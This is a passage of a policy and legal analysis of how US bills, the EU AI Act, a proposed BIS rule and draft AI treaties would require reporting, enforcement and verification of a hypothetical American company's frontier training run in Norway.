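None of these bills is close to becoming law. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the House had not taken up any of the 11 AI bills its committees approved over the summer. Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published the SAFE text as a discussion draft on December 2, and Schiff introduced MONITOR a day later, according to Targeted News Service. Like the Remote Access Security Act, they would have to pass before this Congress ends in January or start again.

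### Federal law and the state laws

Congress could also remove the state duties. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws it targeted. Another federal draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), DLA Piper expects that these could include the three frontier laws.

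The newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). For training runs, this matters mainly for what states could require later. Blocking SB 53 would not deprive California of any notice of training runs, because SB 53 requires none, but it would probably stop the state from adding such a duty later.

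### When each government would learn about the example run

Suppose the Delaware company decides on March 1 to train its model in Norway. The run lasts from June 1 to August 29, the staff begin using the model on September 1, and the company releases it in the United States and the EU on December 1. If all of these rules were in force, the company would have to give its first information about the model by these dates:

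| Rule | Latest date | What the government learns |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if the planned total triggers the duty | March 15 | The model will exceed 10^25 operations |
| BIS proposal of 2024 | April 15 | The company plans a run above 10^26 |
| EU AI Act, if only the actual total counts | June 17 | The model has exceeded 10^25 operations |
| SAFE draft | Before September 1 | Results of tests on the finished model |
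| MONITOR bill | Before December 1 | Whatever the company submits for approval |
| SB 53 and the July FRONTIER bill | December 1 | The contents of a public report on the model |

On the Commission's reading, it would learn about the model a month before BIS would have, even though the company is American and the chips are outside the EU. Under SB 53 or FRONTIER, the company would publish its report 94 days after training ended. A large developer might submit its summary of internal risks earlier, depending on its quarterly schedule and whether it had assessed the new model by then.

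The dates are late because release is the trigger. A legislature could keep the market tie and choose an earlier trigger. The FRONTIER bill, for example, could require registered developers to list the runs they plan for the next six months. Developers must already update their statements when the listed information changes, so a new run would require a new filing. This would cover a Norwegian lab with American customers and at least $1 billion in relevant spending, wherever it trained its models. It would miss a lab's first large run if the lab had not yet registered.

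### The same run by different developers

The table below shows how the three texts with the clearest definitions would apply to a run in Norway, assuming the developers are large enough for the fuller duties.

| Developer and use of the model | EU AI Act | SB 53 | July FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company offers it in the US and EU | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Norwegian subsidiary trains it, US parent offers it in the US and EU | Applies to the parent | Applies to the subsidiary; parent unclear | Applies to the subsidiary; parent unclear |
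| Norwegian lab offers it in the US and EU | Applies | Applies if the lab has a sufficient link to California | Applies |
| US company uses it only internally | Usually does not apply | Summaries of internal risk | Summaries of internal risk |
| Norwegian lab offers it only in Japan | Does not apply | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply |

The two American texts may leave a gap when a subsidiary trains the model, because they define a developer as whoever trained it. The Norwegian subsidiary trained the model and takes part in foreign commerce by licensing it to the Delaware parent. But its public report is due only when it makes the model available to a "third party", and neither text specifies whether a parent company is one. If it isn't, the subsidiary owes no public report because it hasn't deployed the model, and the parent, which has deployed it, owes none because it didn't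 train it. In practice, the parent would often fine-tune the model before selling it, which could make it a developer. The EU's wider definition of a provider avoids this gap.

The reach of the words "foreign commerce" is also somewhat uncertain. *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991) concerned an American working for an American company in Saudi Arabia. The employment law in that case covered businesses in commerce and defined commerce broadly, but the Supreme Court held that this did not show clearly enough that Congress meant the law to apply abroad. Congress amended the law the same year to cover Americans working abroad for American companies or for foreign companies that American companies control.

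A developer could use that case against the FRONTIER bill. The argument would be weak against a report due when the developer releases a model to Americans, because the release happens in the United States. It would be stronger against a duty to assess how a Norwegian lab uses its model in its Oslo offices. Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence saying that the act applies to training and internal use abroad. That sentence would be even more necessary if Congress added a duty to report training runs.

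### Models that stay inside the company

A duty that begins at release does not cover a developer's use of an unreleased model. The developer may use the model for months before releasing it, or never release it. It could have the model write software or do AI research, or use the model's answers to train a smaller model for sale.

The EU act is weakest on models that companies use only internally. Its recitals, the explanatory statements before the articles, exclude a company's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that answers customers' questions behind the scenes would be covered, but one that helps engineers design the next model might not be, even if training it took ten times as much computation as any model the company sells in Europe.

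SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill both cover internal use, but only for large developers and mainly through summaries of risk. FRONTIER goes further for very large developers, because the outside organisation that assesses them must consider internal use and can demand unredacted records. However, its reports may be six months apart, so the whole example run could fit between two of them. The SAFE draft has the strongest rule, because the government would test a model before the company's own staff could use it. MONITOR's approval requirement applies to release.

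The wording of the market tie matters for models that a company uses only internally. The EU's test is whether the company offers the particular model. FRONTIER's test is whether the company operates in American commerce and whether anyone makes the model available or uses it in that commerce. A Delaware company that sells an older model but keeps its new one for its engineers in California would find it hard to escape FRONTIER's test. A Norwegian lab that sells its older model to Americans but uses its new one only in Oslo has a much better chance of escaping it.

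### Leaving a market, or never entering it

A developer can avoid a duty that depends on offering a model by not offering it. Meta did something close to this in Europe in 2024, when it announced that it would withhold its coming multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, because it considered European regulation unpredictable. The Llama 3.2 licence then denied rights to those models to people living in the EU and companies based there. The case shows that a large company will withhold a model from a rich market when it dislikes the rules. But Meta's complaint was largely about data protection, so the case does not show that a two-week notice would lead a developer to do the same.

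Keeping a model out completely is harder, especially when anyone can download the weights. Meta's licence still let Europeans use products that contained the restricted models. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product for sale there, that company counts as the model's provider. It then has to notify the Commission about a training run that someone else carried out, possibly a year earlier, and it may not know how many operations the run took.

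Withdrawing after release has less effect on what the government knows. The Commission would keep the notice it had received, but the developer would not have to tell it about later models not offered in Europe. The developer would also keep the weights and could still use and sell the model elsewhere.

What a country can require of developers as a condition of doing business there therefore depends partly on how much its market is worth to them. Few frontier developers could do without American customers, and a company with its staff in California could not leave American commerce without moving the whole business. South Korea has less bargaining power. If it alone required 60 days' notice of every large run, a foreign lab worried about secrecy might launch there last, after training was over and its competitors already knew about the model.

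## Can a home state enforce and check a report about a run on foreign soil?

A nationality-based duty covers a Delaware company when it trains in Norway, but the US government could still have trouble enforcing the duty or checking the report. If the company refused to report, a federal court would have to agree that the statute applies to a run in Norway. If the company did report, officials would need a way to verify the report, and much of the evidence would be in Norway.

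### When does an American statute apply abroad?

US courts presume that federal statutes apply only at home, and the modern version of that presumption comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd* (2010). Australian investors who had bought shares in an Australian bank outside the United States sued in New York, claiming that the bank's mortgage subsidiary in Florida had manipulated its financial models. They lost, even though the alleged deception took place in Florida, because the securities law they relied on had no clear foreign reach and concerned share purchases and sales in the United States. In the full opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, the Court accepted that most such cases have some contact with American territory, but said the presumption would be a "craven watchdog" if it gave way to any domestic activity.

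In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the court turned the presumption into a two-step test. It applied the test to trademarks in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Abitron Austria GmbH et al. v. Hetronic International, Inc* (2023):

1. The court looks for an unmistakable instruction from Congress that the provision applies to foreign conduct. If it finds one, the provision applies abroad, within any limits Congress set.
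2. If it finds none, it identifies the provision's "focus", meaning what Congress wanted to regulate or protect. It then asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. If so, the provision applies, even if other conduct took place abroad.

RJR Nabisco shows what counts as an unmistakable instruction that a law applies abroad. The law in that case defines racketeering by listing other crimes. Several of these plainly cover some foreign conduct, and at least one can only be committed abroad.

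Abitron shows how much the second step can matter. An American maker of remote controls for construction equipment had won about $96 million from foreign companies that used its trademarks, mostly in Europe. The justices unanimously set the judgment aside but disagreed about the reason. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Holds that Trademark Statute Applies Only to Domestic Conduct* explains that the law arguably focuses on confused consumers, who might be in the United States even when the companies put the trademarks on their products abroad. Five justices held that courts should look at where the defendant used the trademark, while the other four would have looked at where consumers were likely to be confused.

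### Would the DPA cover a report on a Norwegian run?

Suppose BIS had finalised its rule and the Delaware company refused to report its Norwegian run. Even if the DPA allows AI reporting, which is disputed, the government would first need a clear instruction that section 705, the Act's power to require information, applies abroad.

The words "any person" would not be enough to extend the Defense Production Act (DPA) abroad. In Abitron, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that general terms such as "any" and "every" do not overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality. The U.S. Code's *Territorial application of chapter* also weighs against foreign reach, because it applies the DPA to the United States, its territories and possessions, and the District of Columbia. The government could reply that Congress wrote this section in 1950 to include places like Puerto Rico, and was not thinking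 about American companies' operations abroad. That may be right, but the section still does not direct courts to apply the DPA in a foreign country such as Norway.

Other parts of the DPA would not help much to establish foreign reach. Its definition of national defence includes military assistance to foreign nations, but in Morrison the court refused to infer foreign reach from a passing mention of foreign countries. The Act's new title on outbound investment would not help much either, because the test for foreign reach applies to each provision separately.

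BIS's proposal expressly covered foreign branches, but that wording could not extend the agency's authority, because the Supreme Court confirmed in Morrison that a regulation cannot go further than the statute that authorises it.

The government would therefore probably have to win at the second step, by arguing that the company performs its duty at home. Section 705 gives the president information about American industry, and it regulates the act of providing that information. The company's staff would write the report in California and email it to BIS. A 1916 criminal case, *United States v. Lombardo*, supports this view. A defendant in Seattle had failed to file a statement with an immigration official in Washington, DC, and the Supreme Court treated Washington as the place of the offence.

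The company would answer that the training run triggers the duty, and the run is in Norway. It could compare its case with Morrison, in which the statute punished deception only in connection with certain share sales, so where the sales took place mattered more than where the deception did. It could add that if a duty to send a form to Washington always counted as domestic, an agency could demand reports about anything anywhere. Congress has also passed a separate law for surveys of American investment abroad, which suggests that it knows how to ask for information about foreign operations when it wants it.

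The government has the better argument when the company's managers and records are in California. The purpose of the presumption is partly to avoid conflict between American law and foreign law, and a report does not require anyone in Norway to train differently. The argument gets weaker as more of the required work moves abroad:

| What section 705 would require | Where someone would have to do it | Likely result |
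|---|---|---|
| Delaware company with staff in California reports its Norwegian run | United States | Probably allowed |
| Delaware company with all its staff in Norway reports the run | Norway, although the report goes to Washington | Uncertain |
| Norwegian subsidiary reports the run itself | Norway, although the report goes to Washington | Probably not allowed |
| Company admits BIS inspectors to the Norwegian site | Norway | Probably not allowed |

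An American engineer working for a Norwegian lab in Oslo would also have a good defence. In *Morrison*, the Supreme Court noted that US employment law had not protected the American worker in *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* while he worked in Saudi Arabia, even though his employer had hired him in Houston. BIS's definition included American citizens everywhere, but section 705 may not cover those abroad.

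Congress could remove most of these doubts by naming the foreign activity in the statute. Another section of the securities law at issue in Morrison does this, covering certain trades in American companies' shares on exchanges outside US jurisdiction. A reporting statute could similarly cover training "within or outside the United States" by any company formed under US law.

### Can a court order records from Norway?

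If the duty applies, BIS will want more than the company's summary, such as training logs, contracts and electricity bills, which may be on a server in Oslo. In ordinary US litigation, a court can order a company to produce records in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever they are. Control generally means a legal right to obtain the records on demand, and some courts also accept a practical ability to obtain them. A court enforcing a DPA subpoena would probably use a similar test.

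The leading case on records abroad is *Marc Rich & Co. v. United States* (1983). A grand jury investigating possible tax evasion demanded records from a Swiss commodities company that did business in New York through a subsidiary. The company refused, and a judge fined it $50,000 a day. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the order, writing that the test for the production of documents "is control, not location."

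The Delaware company clearly controls the records of its Oslo branch. It would usually control those of a wholly owned Norwegian subsidiary too, since it can tell the subsidiary's directors to hand them over. It might have no such right over a Norwegian lab in which it holds a 30% stake. Courts may also consider whether the two companies share managers and whether the parent normally receives the subsidiary's records. If the parent's own reporting duty made a subsidiary's records relevant, BIS could sometimes obtain them through the parent, even if the subsidiary had no duty to report.

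US judges weigh a host state's secrecy law against the need for the records, and can order the company to hand them over even where doing so would break that law.

The presumption against foreign reach can still limit a demand for records. In 2016, the same appeals court held that a US warrant did not cover customers' emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. It distinguished Marc Rich, which concerned a company's own business records. In 2018, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires communications and cloud providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it, if investigators follow the right procedure. That could help investigators get an American provider's records of a customer in Norway. The DPA has no similar provision for data stored abroad.

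Under the U.S. Code, the Delaware company could keep its original files where it normally does and provide copies that it certified under oath. If the company was about to break the rule, the president could ask a federal court to order compliance, even before a deadline had passed. The government could still prosecute a violation committed while the DPA was in force, even if the authority later expired.

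None of this works well against a foreign company with no American business. For example, a US court has few ways to compel a Norwegian lab with no office, customers or property in the United States.

### How could officials check the report?

A court can order a company to hand over a training log, but the order cannot show that the log is complete. The company might report one run and leave out another at a different site. Officials could compare the log with cloud invoices, bank payments, chip purchases and messages between engineers in California. Section 705 also lets the government take sworn testimony. These sources are most useful when several people or companies would have to lie in the same way to hide a run, so they are least useful when the company owns the site and produces most of the records itself.

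The next step in checking a report is to visit the data centre. Section 705 allows the inspection of "premises or property", but an American official would still need Norway's consent to enter a data centre there. The company's permission might not be enough, although a government might not object if American engineers came to look at machines at the owner's invitation. Singapore cooperated in this way in the Megaspeed investigation.

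The United States has sometimes obtained foreign governments' consent to inspections by putting pressure on their companies. Since 2002, American law has provided for inspections of accounting firms, at home and abroad, that audit companies listed on US exchanges. China blocked full inspections for years. In 2020, Congress threatened to ban trading in the shares of companies whose auditors could not be inspected, which would have affected many large Chinese companies. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and the American audit regulator announced that December that it had obtained full access. A similar threat might persuade a host state to admit inspectors to data centres, but this depends on companies there needing something from the United States. Even with that leverage, getting access to the auditors in China took most of two years after Congress acted.

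A home state can look for data centres by satellite without the host state's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellite images can be used to reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100 chips, mainly from their cooling equipment. The example site, at up to 153 megawatts, is far above that threshold. The United States could therefore confirm that the site existed and perhaps that it was running, but it could not tell from a photograph whether the machines were training a model, or whose model it was.

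Public records are more useful for finding who owns AI chips than for finding where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had traced more than three quarters of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but had identified the facilities for only 15%. A government should do better, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources. But a home state may still know that its company owns 100,000 chips without knowing exactly where they are.

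Norwegian officials could visit the site and check the operator's records. The best way to check a report filed in the United States would therefore probably be to compare it with one filed in Norway, if the two governments agreed to do so.

### How does the penalty compare with the cost of a run?

The proposed rule set a maximum fine of $10,000 and a possible year in prison. At $2 per chip-hour, the example cluster costs $200,000 an hour to rent, so the fine equals three minutes of rent, or about 0.002% of the run's $432 million cost. A general sentencing law that overrides most lower fines in older statutes could raise the maximum for a company to $200,000, which equals one hour of rent.

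The gap is even wider for a company that owns its cluster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025. At that rate, the $10,000 fine is about a third of the price of one of the 100,000 chips the company would own.

Fines for contempt of court could be larger, because a judge can set them at a level meant to make a company obey. The fine of $50,000 a day in Marc Rich would total $4.5 million over 90 days, about 1% of the cost of the example run, but a judge today could set a much higher fine.

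Filing a false report is riskier than filing none. A separate federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency. An executive might risk filing nothing on the argument that the DPA does not apply in Norway, but would have less reason to sign a report that left out a run.

### How have treaties combined territory and nationality?

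The United States cannot give itself the right to inspect a Norwegian site, but Norway can accept such inspections in a treaty. Two arms treaties show how to divide responsibility between home and host states.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and regulates chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses. Article VI makes each member responsible for such chemicals on its territory and in other places under its jurisdiction or control. Article VII requires each member to outlaw banned activities in those places and to apply its criminal law to its nationals who take part in them anywhere in the world.

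This last duty covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings. A member must be able to prosecute its citizen for making a nerve agent abroad, but the treaty does not require it to prosecute a company on the basis of nationality alone. A direct copy of Article VII for AI would bind the Delaware company's American engineers in Oslo but not necessarily the company.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) puts less weight on nationality. Under Article III, members without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The safeguards cover peaceful nuclear activities on a member's territory, under its jurisdiction, or "carried out under its control anywhere".

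The phrase "control anywhere" in Article III refers to control of the activity, whereas Article VI of the chemical convention refers to control of the place. Suppose a US government agency trained a model on machines it rented in a privately owned Norwegian building. The agency would control the training but not the building. A clause modelled on Article III would therefore make the United States responsible as well as Norway, while one modelled on Article VI might make only Norway responsible.

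The table shows how the three clauses would apply to AI training if "jurisdiction" means authority over a place, as it mostly does in practice under these treaties, and if every country is a member, except where noted.

| Case | Places (chemical convention, Article VI) | Nationals abroad (chemical convention, Article VII) | Territory or control (NPT, Article III) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware company trains at a private site in Norway | Norway | United States, for its citizens on the staff | Norway |
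| US agency trains on rented machines in Norway | Norway | United States, for its citizens on the staff | Norway and the United States |
| Norwegian lab trains in Virginia | United States | Norway, for its citizens on the staff | United States |
| American engineer trains a model for a local lab in a non-member country | Nobody | United States, for the engineer | Nobody |

A clause on nationals is most useful where no member controls the place or the activity. It lets the United States prosecute an American engineer at the lab, but it gives nobody a right to visit the lab. The NPT's control clause, in contrast, puts a state's own project abroad under international safeguards, but it doesn't cover a private citizen who works for someone else.

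Inspections under both treaties depend on the state where the site is. Members of the chemical convention declare their relevant plants and admit international inspectors, and any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country. The convention's annex on verification calls a country with another member's facilities on its territory a "Host State". A Host State that has joined the convention must help the inspectors. If it hasn't joined, the member responsible for the facility must take all necessary measures to get them in and, if it fails, show that it tried.

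American practice reflects the same division. Scher and colleagues note that Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that Commerce Department regulations support the law. Under this system, BIS collects declarations from plants in the United States, whatever the owner's nationality. So although BIS proposed a nationality-based duty for AI developers, it already administers a territory-based one for chemical plants. Foreign inspectors can visit those plants because the United States has agreed to it.

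Such a system can operate on a large scale. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities and uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. But it mostly checks material that inspectors can count, weigh and seal. A training run produces a file that the developer can copy, so an inspector who arrives after the run may find only chips now used for something else.

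### Who would declare a run under an AI treaty?

Researchers have proposed several international agreements on AI, mostly to limit dangerous development rather than just to report it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight such proposals. Seven include a registry of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, and five include reports on how owners use their computing power. The paper assesses whether the measures would work technically but leaves aside legal problems and conflicts over sovereignty, so it does not settle which government should report when an American company trains a model in Norway.

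*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) separates domestic rules from treaties. It describes domestic rules as binding developers and computing providers that operate within a country's borders, and gives the 2023 US order as an example. The BIS proposal doesn't fit that description very well, because it would have covered American companies abroad. The paper's description of a treaty is more useful for checking a run on foreign soil. An international body, perhaps modelled on those for nuclear or chemical weapons, would have authority to inspect sites in all member countries.

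The draft by Scher and colleagues covers declarations in more detail. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, so the example run would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need a report and approval before they began. The example cluster would pass the reporting threshold in just over four minutes and reach the ban in about seven hours.

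Article IV of the draft requires each member to report its own runs and those of "any entity within its jurisdiction". The draft's definitions do not include "jurisdiction", so the phrase could cover companies formed under the member's law, companies operating on its territory, or both. If the Delaware company planned a run of 10^23 operations in Norway, the United States might have to report it because the company is American, and Norway might have to because the computers are there. Each government could also argue that the duty belonged to the other.

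The rule on clusters is clearer in practice. Each member must give a new international technical body a register of every cluster within its jurisdiction that is larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. The register must include the chips' location, type and number, serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The member must update it at least every 90 days. Norway would be the natural country to list a cluster in Norway, since its officials could count the chips there.

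The draft also ties inspection to the country where the run takes place. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present at the training site and give written approval before a reportable run could start. For a challenge inspection, the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours of a decision by the treaty's council, initially the United States and China. Norway would therefore have to let the inspectors in even if the United States had declared the run. A member would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the council changed the limit.

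Scher and colleagues consider cross-border projects in their article on banned research. In a note, they describe a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. To make all three countries responsible, the article forbids members to fund, host, supervise or otherwise assist banned research. The article on training runs has no similar list. A reporting treaty could adapt the idea by requiring the host state to declare the cluster and the developer's home state to declare the run, both under the same reference number.

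### Double reporting

Under that arrangement, two governments would report on the same activity, and the company might have to prepare two sets of documents. But the treaty body could compare the declarations. If the United States declared a run of 3.1 × 10^26 operations and Norway declared a cluster that could perform only half of that in 90 days, the body would know that something was missing. It might count one run as two if the declarations didn't share a reference number.

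International tax reporting has a simpler solution. Under OECD rules, the top company of a large multinational group generally sends its home tax authority one report covering the group's activities in every country, and that authority shares it with the other countries' authorities. If it does not, a host country can in some cases require the local subsidiary to file a copy. An AI agreement could use the same order, so that an American company's Norwegian subsidiary would file only if the American report did not reach Norway.

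### Secrecy

A more serious objection is that reports could reveal valuable secrets to rivals. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires the report on a run to include all the training code and data, although officials could examine them at the site under supervision. The technical body would pass information about declared runs to both the United States and China. Norway's membership could therefore give Chinese officials information about the methods of an American company that trained there. The draft limits copying and requires strong security, but these protections may not reassure a company whose methods are worth more than its chips.

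*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes declarations about who owns computing power, which include information about data centres, from declarations about workloads, which describe how a developer produced a particular model or output. Ownership information is less directly useful to competitors than workload information. It could still help an enemy choose targets, though according to the report, deterrence and physical protection could reduce that risk.

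The host state can check clusters without seeing any code, which is a good reason to begin with them. But a list of clusters does not show what they are used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats undeclared work on declared clusters as a separate problem from undeclared clusters, and a treaty would need to deal with both. A short notice of a run's developer, dates and number of operations would reveal much less than the full code but still give inspectors something to check.

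Congress would probably also have to authorise BIS to share such reports routinely with Norway or a treaty body. Under section 705, the government may disclose information it obtains in confidence only if the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence.

### Countries that stay out

A developer could train in a country that has not joined. That country would not have to declare the run or allow inspections, so only the home state's duty would remain. If the developer were American, the United States could still demand its records and question its staff. If the developer also came from a non-member country, nobody would have to report the run.

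The NPT has had this problem with non-members for decades. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left the treaty. But a government can take part without being a member. Taiwan, for example, accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement that also involves the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement with Taiwan for AI, since it makes most of the world's AI chips.

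The draft treaty is meant to make staying out unattractive. Members would generally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, although companies from those countries could still rent monitored chips inside the treaty area. If a country tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Those measures would be far out of proportion to a missing report, so an agreement that only required reporting would have to rely mainly on controlling access to chips and markets.

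Access to chips would matter little to a country that already had enough of its own. Koopmanschap and Barten expect new chips to be fairly easy to track because so few companies make them, but they expect finding hidden chips to become impractical as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. Members could still spot a site from above if it were as large as the one in the example, but they would have to rely on spies or whistleblowers to learn what it was training.
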